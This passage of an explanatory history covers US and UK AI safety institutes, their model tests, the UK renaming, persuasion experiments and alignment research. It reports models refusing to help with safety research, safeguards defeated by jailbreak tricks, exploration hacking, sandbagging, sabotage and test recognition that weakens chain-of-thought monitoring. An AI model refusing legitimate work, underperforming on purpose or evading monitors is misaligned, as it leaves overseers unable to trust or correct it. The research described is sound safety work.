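| Software and AI development | Improving other AI models; 57% on a scale where 100% is the best human result (best comparison model 48%) | 66% of software engineering tasks (best comparison model 64%) |
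| Safeguards | Public tricks defeated them in most cases | Public and private tricks routinely defeated them |

The scores of 32.5 and 35 per cent in the American cyber test differ by a single challenge, 13 solved against 14. NIST warned in its summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, that small differences might fall within the margin of error. The clearest finding came from biology. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, the model did much worse than human experts when it worked alone, but slightly better than the experts when testers let it write and run code with standard biology software. The testers would have missed this if they had only asked the model questions. But the questions covered ordinary laboratory work, and the American testers did not examine knowledge of biological weapons.

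The two institutes gave Anthropic their findings before it launched the model on 22 October 2024 and published them four weeks later. They declined to say whether the model was safe, as the British institute had in May. They had spent far less on running the model than paying a person to do the same work would have cost, so a determined user might get more out of it.

The American tests relied on material that outsiders had already published, while the British had written most of their own cyber challenges. Public tests are cheap, which suited the institute's small budget, and easy for others to repeat, which suited NIST's scientific habits as a standards agency. The record does not show which reason mattered more. But developers can train their models on public tests, which is why the British kept most of theirs secret.

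A second joint test, of OpenAI's o1, gave the two governments conflicting results. In NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, published in December 2024, o1 solved 45 per cent of the American cyber challenges, ten points more than the best comparison model. On the British apprentice-level tasks it solved 36 per cent, ten points fewer than the best comparison model. The tested version had trouble using tools, and its extra successes in the American set were all in cryptography. A government with only one of these tests could have misjudged whether o1 was better at hacking than its predecessors.

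That autumn, the two institutes and their counterpart in Singapore practised joint testing on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. NIST reported that they knowingly used some benchmarks that were probably too easy for the model, because they wanted to learn how to work together.

### TRAINS and the turn to national security

In late October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, which made the institute the centre of the government's testing of advanced models. To put this into practice, the institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on 20 November, with itself as chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency; the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cyber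 defence agency; and the National Institutes of Health.

The taskforce covered nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cyber security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Its members would work together to develop tests and carry out red-teaming and risk assessments. The named subjects did not include synthetic content, which had been a prominent part of the institute's remit a year earlier. The institute had not given up its other work, but its new partnerships and duties within government mostly concerned security.

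The effect on testing was quick. For the o1 evaluation, specialists from the National Security Agency and the cyber defence agency helped with the cyber tests, and others from the National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. An institute with $10 million could not have hired this range of experts. Most of the experts it could borrow worked on security, which probably shifted its research towards security too.

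The institute began turning towards security under Biden, while it still had "safety" in its name, so Donald Trump's election victory on 5 November cannot explain the whole change. The memorandum came before the election, and the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* records that Biden issued it to meet a requirement in his 2023 order. Officials may well have expected a national security taskforce to survive a change of president better than a programme on synthetic content. If so, they were right, since TRAINS was still growing in May 2026.

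### What a successor could undo

Trump had promised to repeal Executive Order 14110, and people disagreed about how much of the institute depended on it. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who had earlier been named a research director at the British institute, told VentureBeat that NIST's staff were federal employees, not political appointees, so the work was "not at the whims of whoever is in power". This was true of most of the scientists but less true of the institute's leadership and priorities, because its director had helped write the order and the Commerce Secretary belonged to the president's cabinet.

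The compulsory company reports and the deadlines for guidance depended directly on the order. Access to models depended on voluntary agreements that either side could abandon. Congress provided the money, and NIST's scientists could go on studying how to measure AI under any president. Trump rescinded the order soon after returning to office, but this did not in itself abolish the institute (Fortune, 2025). The institute no longer had instructions from the president, and no law set out what it should do.

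Several groups had tried to get such a law. When the House Science Committee took up AI bills in September 2024, Haley Stevens, a Democratic member, complained that the United States was spending too little on its institute. By December, industry groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others were pressing Congress to fund the institute and make it permanent, according to Bloomberg Government. Mike Rounds, a Republican who helped lead the Senate's AI caucus, supported NIST's work, and his Democratic counterpart, Martin Heinrich, thought most senators considered it important. Ted Cruz, who was about to chair the Senate's commerce and science committee, was a strong critic of Biden's order.

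The campaign did not succeed before Biden left office, and in 2026 members of Congress were still proposing bills to give the institute's successor a legal basis. Dean Ball, a policy researcher at George Mason University, wrote in November 2024 that many Republicans associated "AI safety" with progressive politics and censorship by technology companies. He also thought a Republican administration would find it easier than a Democratic one to focus on major AI risks.

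## The UK renaming of 2025 and the fate of research on society

Peter Kyle, the British science secretary, announced in Munich on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. Donald Trump had returned to the White House less than a month earlier. Kyle's department told the press that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, while Kyle insisted that its work would not change. The institute's plans and publications over the next eighteen months suggest that most of its work did not change, but its work on bias did.

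### The announcement

The UK government first explained the new name in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Ministers said the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would study crime jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry. One of its subjects would be AI-made images of child sexual abuse, in line with a plan announced that month to ban possession of AI tools optimised for making them. Ministers did not say how large the team would be or what it would cost.

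The institute would also work more closely with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (the Ministry of Defence's research body), the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre. Ministers' statement that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" drew most of the criticism.

Ten days later Kyle explained the change to Parliament. In a letter to the committee chair, Chi Onwurah, Kyle (2025) argued that the name matched what the public expected of such a body, and that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. He also said he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, including open models, which anyone can download and modify. In a written statement to the Commons, Kyle (2025) added that American companies had led the way in taking security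 risks seriously but that Britain needed to scrutinise all models, probably a reference to Chinese ones.

The government's wording changed over those ten days. Ministers presented a reset to journalists, saying in the press release that national security and protection from crime would "become founding principles" of British AI policy from that day. In the written statement to the Commons, they described the policy as continuity, saying that these would "continue to be a driving principle". The line on bias also softened, from what the institute "will not focus on" to what its work "does not centre on", although Kyle kept the firmer version in his letter to Onwurah.

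### Paris and Washington

The announcement came in the same week as an international AI summit in Paris. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain then refused to sign the summit's declaration. British officials complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

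Several observers connected these events. Meyer (2025) wrote in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the new mission appeared to be part of a British strategy of falling into step with Trump. MacKenzie's post for Americans for Responsible Innovation, *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, also discussed the renaming alongside Vance's speech. By November, *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, 2025) stated outright that Britain had aligned itself with new American priorities. The public evidence for this is mostly the order of events, and Kyle gave Parliament different reasons. He was not copying an American renaming either, because the American institute kept "safety" in its name until June.

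The mention of free speech is better evidence that ministers had Washington in mind, though this is still an inference. Free speech was not among the research topics in the institute's founding paper, so ministers were disowning work that the institute had never announced. A British government that wanted to keep testing models with the Americans had good reason to reassure Republicans who associated AI safety with censorship.

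Domestic politics could also explain much of the change. In January Keir Starmer had told ministers in a letter to make AI adoption and growth a top priority, according to LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* (2025). Kyle said the new name would help "to unleash AI and grow the economy", and on the same day he announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its Claude models in public services. A government encouraging people to use AI could more easily defend an institute that dealt with hackers and fraudsters than one that looked for discrimination in AI products.

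### The dispute over what had changed

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, supported Kyle's claim of continuity, saying that its "focus from the start has been on security". There was some evidence for this, since the institute had limited its tests of misuse to chemical, biological and cyber capabilities a year earlier, and crime and security were already part of its remit. But LBC reported that until that week the remit had also included AI's wider effects on society, the risk of AI acting autonomously, and the strength of safeguards.

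Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the government had explicitly cut bias out of the institute's scope. He warned that a range of harms ministers had promised to tackle through the institute could go unaddressed. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and thought that ignoring such risks could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, told The Independent that if the government ignored the data companies used for training, it would leave decisions about that data to the most powerful internet platforms.

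Meyer claimed more broadly that the institute no longer watched societal risks at all and no longer seemed to focus on AI that escapes human control. The second claim was soon out of date. Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, in both of his documents of 24 February and warned that risks could come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

Another group of critics thought the institute was getting too close to the security services. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* took the defence partnership as a sign that Britain was moving towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, where the models' own cyber vulnerabilities could do serious damage. Kyle's letter describes the partnership more narrowly. It says the defence laboratory helps assess how far advanced AI could assist dangerous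 science, which is a study of risk and does not commit the armed forces to using the models. Outsiders cannot check how the partnership developed because the institute publishes very little about this work.

### The scope before and after

In May 2025 the AI Security Institute published a research agenda, so readers can compare its plans after the renaming with its founding paper of November 2023.

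| Area | Founding paper, November 2023 | Research agenda, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Included | Included, with more realistic simulated networks planned |
| Chemistry and biology | Included | Included as "dual-use science", details withheld |
| Other crime | Not a separate area | New criminal misuse team |
| Loss of control | Deceiving overseers, self-replication, resisting intervention | Included and expanded, with separate work on control and alignment |
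| Safeguards | Included | Included |
| Persuasion and psychological effects | Included | Human influence team |
| Disinformation, democracy and trust | Included | Mass spread of AI-generated content, as one risk among several |
| Dependence on AI in workplaces and vital services | Not listed | New societal resilience team |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Not among the risk areas |
| Privacy | Included | Not among the risk areas |

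Most of the original programme survived the renaming, but research on bias and privacy was clearly lost. The institute had already left bias out of its stated priorities in October 2024, and the renaming made that omission policy.

The agenda also added work on societal resilience, which the institute called "a new research activity for 2025". The institute planned to use data, interviews and field observation to track how businesses, public bodies and individuals were using AI. The team would look for risks such as people relying too heavily on AI, markets becoming unstable as AI agents interact, jobs changing, and vital infrastructure failing because it depends on AI. The institute said it would concentrate on sectors where people encounter AI in ways they cannot necessarily control or consent to. This focus is close to Birtwistle's concern about harm to the public, but it leaves out the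 particular harm he named.

The human influence team planned to study deliberate persuasion and deception, emotional bonds with chatbots, and influence too subtle for users to notice. It also wanted to know whether AI advice on health, relationships and careers leaves people better or worse off. In one of its studies, people and a chatbot play a game over text. A detective questions another player, who has been told either to be honest or to deceive, and tries to work out that player's gender. The chatbot can play either role, so researchers can measure how well it lies and how well it detects lies.

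This game helps explain why research on persuasion outlasted research on bias. The institute chose its subjects partly by whether they could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. A model that can deceive people could help a fraudster or a foreign propagandist, or deceive the staff who supervise it. The institute described such behaviour as a critical link in the chain leading to loss of control. Biased career advice, like that in the institute's 2023 experiment, may harm many people, but it is much harder to present as a threat to national security.

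The agenda treated crime as a separate research area. The criminal misuse team had begun working with the Home Office and the police to map how offenders might use AI, and had started testing whether models would comply with criminal requests. It next planned to compare people who had AI help with people who had only internet search, and to test models that produce sound, images and video. Three months after ministers had put child sexual abuse material at the front of the Munich announcement, the agenda included it only as an emerging area that the institute was exploring.

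### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is better evidence of what the institute did than its agenda, which shows only what it intended to do. The report, published on 18 December 2025 according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), summarises two years of testing on more than 30 systems and is mainly about security. The best models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, compared with about a tenth of the time in early 2024, and one model was the first to complete any expert-level task. Testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, but this was getting harder. They needed ten minutes to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat those of another model released six months later. The success rate in simplified tests of self-replication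 rose from under 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

The report also has a chapter on society, which contains six of the report's 25 charts, twice as many as the chapter on safeguards. The number of charts is only a crude measure of emphasis. Some of the chapter's data runs to July 2025, so the research continued after February.

The chapter covers only political persuasion and information, emotional dependence, and AI in critical sectors. It omits changes in the labour market, which were on the agenda's list of large-scale risks in May. The institute explained that it studied effects on society that were closely tied to what AI models could do, as opposed to "more diffuse economic or environmental effects".

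The findings on political information were fairly reassuring. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32 per cent of chatbot users said they had asked one about election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, which would be about 13 per cent of eligible voters. In experiments, people who researched political issues with a chatbot gained as much accurate knowledge as people who searched the internet, and both groups came to believe less misinformation. The institute warned that other studies had found otherwise. Participants in these experiments were looking for information, and nobody had instructed the chatbot to persuade them.

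### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The institute's largest published study of society tested what happens when someone does give a chatbot that instruction. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, run between December 2024 and May 2025. The renaming came in the middle of this period and did not interrupt the work. AISI later announced that the study had appeared in the journal *Science*.

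Participants used a 100-point scale to rate their agreement with statements about a political issue. They then exchanged two to ten messages with one of 19 models, instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statements again. The researchers used 707 issues and compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes. Talking to GPT-4o changed opinions 41 per cent more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

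The researchers wanted to know what makes a model more persuasive, because the answer affects who could use such a model. If size mattered most, only the richest companies and states would have an advantage. Across all the models, ten times more computing in training added about 1.6 points. Later training mattered more, with a difference of 3.5 points between two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size. The researchers also built a second model to choose each reply from at least 12 options by predicting which would be most persuasive. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. Someone with modest equipment could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without the safeguards of a commercial one.

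Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point on average. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or appeal to moral values. The most persuasive models made the most checkable claims, but many of those claims were false. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, since a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one that was not. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of all these methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, with nearly 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate.

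The institute simplified these findings in the Trends Report, writing that persuasiveness increased with size for both open models and the leading companies' models. But Hackenburg and colleagues had found no reliable increase among the companies' models, which differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison. The simplified version makes larger models look more dangerous than the experiments had shown.

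### From opinions to actions

People may not act on the opinions they give in a survey. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up with 14,779 people, in which models asked participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, they had to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and submit the form. Participants whom the models asked to sign were more likely to do so than people who had chatted to an AI about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

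Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on opinions had almost no correlation with the effect on petition signing. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who already did. This weakens the earlier study as a guide to elections, where getting supporters to vote can matter as much as converting opponents. Signing a petition is easy, however, and the researchers had paid people to take part in the conversation.

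### AI against expert persuaders

In 2025 the researchers suggested that AI might out-argue even elite human persuaders, because it can produce so much information so quickly. They tested this between October 2025 and May 2026 and released the results in June 2026 in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They later added a follow-up survey. In all, they analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

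The best human persuaders in each skilled group could win up to £1,000. The debaters chose the ten policy issues that everyone argued about in the first three experiments. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to rely on information. The comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political subject.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
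|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | About 16 hours of paid research and 25 practice conversations | 9.7 | 4.1 |
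| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's mind, and could check what the AI would have written at any point. They then used about 50% more checkable claims but became only one point more persuasive, which could be chance. The AI's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters comes from a comparison within that experiment. Measured the same way, its lead before coaching was 6.0 points. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

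Debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This is good evidence that the AI's advantage came from how much it could write and not from subtler psychology. The advantage therefore also depends partly on the medium, because a person speaking at a meeting or on a doorstep isn't limited by typing speed, and the AI could not say 300 words aloud in a second.

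Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt the other side had made things up. People therefore can't be relied on to notice when a persuasive model is often wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that accuracy would depend mostly on those who build and deploy the model.

For the last experiment, the researchers recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The sums were small, and the canvassers, who usually meet people in person, were typing to strangers.

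Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers recontacted participants from all four experiments. Among the 2,782 who rated their political opinions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the human effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a measurable effect on donations. A single conversation with a chatbot is therefore unlikely to decide many votes unless it happens shortly before an election. The experiments do not show what happens when people talk to the same chatbot every day.

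This research began under the heading of social harm, but the institute now handles it much as it handles security work. It does not let its staff share most of the transcripts, partly because they contain personal data and partly because someone could use them to train a more persuasive model.

### Emotional reliance and critical sectors

Other work had less to do with security. For the Frontier AI Trends Report, the institute surveyed 2,028 people chosen to match the British population. A third had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, 8 per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. Researchers also studied a Reddit forum about Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. During one outage, posts rose to more than 30 times the average of about 33 an hour, and many users described anxiety, restlessness or poor sleep.

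These posts show that some people become strongly attached to a chatbot, but not how common this is, since people who post in such a forum during an outage are not typical users. Randomised trials would be better evidence of harm. The institute said it had run some on AI companionship but left the results out of the report.

In finance, researchers studied more than 1,000 publicly listed connectors that let AI models use outside tools. They used an AI model, with human checks, to sort the connectors by how much they allowed a model to do alone. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new connectors let models take actions such as transferring assets, rather than only read data. The researchers did not verify the publishers' claims or count how many banks or traders used the connectors, so the trend shows only what developers were offering.

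The societal resilience team became a lasting part of the institute. AISI says the team monitors how people use advanced AI in different settings and advises the government on the risks, including those in schools, financial services and national infrastructure. In February 2026 AISI announced a partnership with the voice company ElevenLabs on the security and social implications of AI voices. In May it announced a partnership with Microsoft that included research on societal resilience and tests of dangerous capabilities. Fifteen months after Kyle's announcement, the institute was still starting new work on society, though it depended partly on companies whose products it studied.

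### Where the work on bias went

When the renaming became public, the government did not reply to Meyer's question about who would now monitor bias, and Birtwistle said it was unclear whether ministers still had a plan. Kyle gave an answer on 24 February, when he told Onwurah that his department was dealing with these matters through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning checks that AI systems are fit to use.

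It is unclear whether either programme paid for new research on bias after that. The assurance work may have continued in another form. In a later press release, *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*, the same department described plans to "corner a new AI trust industry". This presented trust in AI as a market for British firms, and a market does not guarantee that anyone will study discrimination if customers do not ask for it.

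The two programmes also had a different purpose from the institute's work. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supported remedies for bias, and assurance mainly concerned businesses adopting AI responsibly. Neither was an obvious place to repeat the career-advice experiment on an unreleased model, because the developers had promised pre-release access to the institute.

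## The UK institute adds alignment research of its own

On 11 March 2025, less than four weeks after its renaming, UK AISI said it would expand from testing models into research on making them safer. In *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, it argued that models' abilities were quickly outpacing the means of limiting the harm they could do. It advertised jobs in its "Solutions teams". One team would work on safeguards against misuse, and two on the danger that developers lose control of a model.

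### Why a testing body turned to remedies

By then the institute could often tell when a model had a dangerous ability, but a warning is of limited use if nobody knows how to make the model safe. Developers design filters and refusal training to stop people from misusing a model, not to stop a model from working against its developers. The institute also studies ways to contain models that may already be misaligned, but it expected these methods to become unreliable once models' work was too difficult for human auditors to check. It therefore also wanted alignment research for later, more capable models.

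The institute did not measure the gap it described, and its testers later found that safeguards against misuse were getting harder to break. Stronger safeguards against misuse are only weak evidence of progress on alignment, however. In May 2025, UK AISI's alignment team wrote that no known technical measure was reliable for AI beyond roughly human level.

Staffing explains the direction of the work at least as well as the technology does. Geoffrey Irving joined the institute from Google DeepMind in April 2024 and soon helped set up a Safety Case Team. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. That August the institute announced plans to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed, and it later split the team into several. The alignment team was still new in April 2025, when *Scaling Alignment Research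 via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) described it to other researchers. The team began with debate, a training method that Irving had proposed in 2018 with Paul Christiano, later the American institute's head of AI safety, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

The renaming probably mattered less, because the institute could have met Peter Kyle's request for a focus on security just by doing more cyber testing.

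### How the alignment team picks problems

The team, headed by Benjamin Hilton, published its agenda on 7 May 2025. The team writes the safety case that a developer would want to make for a very capable system, even though nobody can yet make such a case. It then breaks the case into smaller and smaller claims until each one needs a particular piece of evidence. Where that evidence doesn't exist, the team tries to state the gap as a question that a specialist could answer without knowing the rest of the argument.

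UK AISI thought that researchers left to themselves tend to choose problems that are elegant or easy to test and neglect more important ones. It wanted to recruit complexity theorists (who study how much computation a problem needs), game theorists and cognitive scientists, many of whom had never worked on AI safety. It estimated that existing questions alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as the field had.

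The team concentrated on honesty because a deceptive model could hide whatever its developers most needed to know. Developers could ask an honest model whether a plan would cause harm. Honesty is also easier to define than good behaviour in general, but it isn't enough for safety, because an honest AI doing research can still be wrong.

The team hoped to use what it calls asymptotic guarantees as evidence. These are proofs that a training process will produce a system with a stated property, in all but a small fraction of cases, if it has enough data, training time and computing power. The team feared that tests on current models would reveal too little about much stronger ones, and that a complete proof of a real model's safety might be impossible in practice. An asymptotic guarantee is less demanding than a complete proof, but researchers still have to show that real training gets close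 to the conditions the guarantee assumes.

### The safety case based on debate

Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that people judge to be good. This stops working when people can no longer judge the answers. In a training method called debate, two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a human judge, or a model that imitates one, and the developer rewards the winner. If an honest debater can always expose a lie, a system that lies will lose, so training should make both systems more honest.

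The debaters can't go through every possible argument. They pick one disputed part, argue about that, and repeat this until the question is small enough for the judge to decide. Similarly, a single game of Go between strong players gives evidence of which is better, even though it covers only one of countless possible sequences of moves.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, applied this to a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Each task would take a person 5 to 15 days. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper, after which staff reset the datacentre. The main danger in the sketch is sabotage, such as faking experimental results. To call this arrangement safe, a developer would have to defend four claims.

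| Claim | Support offered | What was missing in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate about as well as possible | Further training brings little improvement | Proof that ordinary training can reach this point; a way to catch a model that holds back |
| An agent that debates well gives correct answers in nearly all cases | An unpublished proof for a new form of debate | Evidence that small errors don't change the conclusion, and that judges don't share the same biases |
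| The error rate stays low once the agent is in use | Training continues during use | Evidence that retraining is frequent enough |
| A few errors cannot cause a disaster | Isolation, regular resets and repeated checks of each paper | A reliable estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take; evidence that separate runs cannot coordinate |

The claim about a few errors depends on how many bad actions sabotage would take. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and makes errors in at most ten of them (0.1 per cent). Buhl and colleagues assumed that the agent chose each error to do as much damage as possible, so the argument works only if sabotage would take clearly more than ten. It fails where one error could be catastrophic, which the researchers acknowledged is probably true of the most dangerous systems.

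Exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying certain behaviours so that training cannot reinforce them, could undermine the whole argument. For example, a debater could avoid ever using a strong counterargument to keep people from learning it. Buhl and colleagues suggested several ways to detect this, such as training one debater further while freezing the other. If the frozen debater's score hardly falls, it was probably already playing as well as it could. But they did not know how to reliably guarantee that a model was not exploration hacking, and they concluded that the argument as a whole was not strong with current techniques.

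### From gaps to projects

Finding the missing proof became a project in complexity theory. Irving told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that the problem behind it had first appeared in experiments at OpenAI, in which Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Dishonest debaters could win with a long, complicated argument that contained a flaw neither side could find. If the honest debater said the argument was flawed, the dishonest one could reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw would be able to point to it.

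One example of such an "obfuscated argument" involves prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims that a huge number is prime, divides its possible factors into a thousand ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. If the number is the product of two large primes, one of those thousand claims is false. The opponent can quickly show that the number is not prime, but finding the false claim means finding a factor, which may take impractically long on any computer.

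*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which appeared that June, changes what the honest side has to do. One debater, the prover, breaks an argument into claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability and does not have to find the flaw. In the prime example, the estimator could give every claim a 99.9 per cent chance of being true. If a thousand such claims are treated as independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37 per cent, so the argument fails even though nobody has found the mistake. The prover could defeat the estimator by showing that a particular estimate was wrong, but it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

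Under this solution, an honest argument can fail in the same way if its conclusion depends on tiny changes in many estimates. The proof therefore assumes that the arguments people care about are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't alter the result. When an argument is unstable, the method gives no answer, which is safe but not useful. Nobody had shown that real research questions are mostly stable. In the 2026 interview, Irving still said there was no good solution to obfuscated arguments, although he allowed that a different form of debate might avoid them. Experiments can't settle this yet, because current models lose accuracy after a couple of rounds of adversarial argument.

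Filling other gaps would require research on people. Random mistakes by judges should average out during training, but the model would learn to exploit a bias that most judges share. Buhl and colleagues suggested trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can compare the verdicts with the correct answers, and studies of how many judges to use and what tools to give them. Theorists could work on the same problem by assuming that people are wrong about some unknown small fraction of questions and looking for a form of debate that signals uncertainty whenever those mistakes could change the answer.

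Earlier experiments show why such tests are necessary. Debate made judges more accurate when the debaters could see information that the judges could not, such as the text of a story, but not when the debaters had no extra information. A superhuman model's advantage might be better reasoning rather than extra information, so the successful experiments may have tested the easier case.

Outside researchers took on some of the remaining questions through the Alignment Project's grants, and the institute kept working on others itself. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* records a December 2025 exercise that compared ten ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform, a problem closely related to exploration hacking.

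### Results by late 2026

The alignment team later examined many AI developers' plan to have AI do much of the alignment research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues argued that this could produce dangerously misleading safety assessments even if the AI doing the research was not trying to deceive anyone. Some parts of research, such as judging what an experiment implies about a future model, are hard for people to check, and AI trained on people's judgements would repeat the mistakes they miss. In most fields later experiments expose such mistakes, but in alignment research a developer might release a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

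Bowkis and colleagues also warned that a hundred reassuring studies are much weaker evidence than they seem if all of them depend on the same faulty assumption. People might avoid being misled by trusting AI-written research less, although this would make the research slower. They would still have to know how much less to trust it, which is difficult when they can't see the errors.

Other researchers soon cited this argument. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that AI systems made progress on ten known failures. In its list of limitations, it cites the warning by Bowkis and colleagues that success on problems with clear measurements may not carry over to open-ended research. The citation is modest evidence of influence, since it does not show that any developer changed its plans.

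A separate project tested current models for the kind of sabotage described in the debate safety case. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four leading models act as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed attempts to undermine safety research, but two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to take part in it. Open refusal is less dangerous than hidden sabotage, but it would still make a model a poor assistant for safety researchers.

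### Will AI become harder to oversee?

Such tests are reassuring only if models behave the same way when nobody is testing them. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examined in *Loss of Oversight* how long developers would be able to rely on these tests and other evidence. They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities, reviewed the literature, and identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse.

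Their main finding was that current oversight depends on features of AI that developers never guaranteed and that may soon disappear. The most informative is chain-of-thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. A monitor can read this text and detect a plan to cheat. If developers switch to models that reason in internal numbers instead of words, monitors will no longer be able to read the reasoning. Memory is a similar problem because today's systems mostly store notes in readable text, but future ones might not.

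Models were already getting better at recognising tests and changing their behaviour, which threatened the validity of some alignment audits. Monitoring only a model's actions would still catch obviously harmful ones, but not a harmful plan made up of innocent-looking steps. Simple tools for reading a model's internal activity were starting to be used, but more advanced ones were not ready for safety-critical work.

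The experts disagreed on important points, including whether models that reason without text would become dominant and whether tempting a model in artificial tests reveals anything about its real character. The researchers' ratings were also judgements. When they called a problem "likely", they meant it had a 55 to 75 per cent chance of reaching the stated severity before AI could do all AI research by itself. The report is better evidence of which features developers should protect than of when oversight will fail.

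Taylor and colleagues recommended that developers track and report changes in these features, keep the useful ones where possible, and invest in replacements. The institute could not require any of this. It also had a direct interest in the matter, because its own evaluators read models' reasoning and depend on models not recognising when they are being tested.

### The teams in 2026

In mid-2025 UK AISI was advertising for people to write safety case sketches in a single alignment team. By 2026 its job advertisements showed alignment work in several parts of the institute. Two further teams, Model Transparency and Situational Awareness, produced the oversight report.

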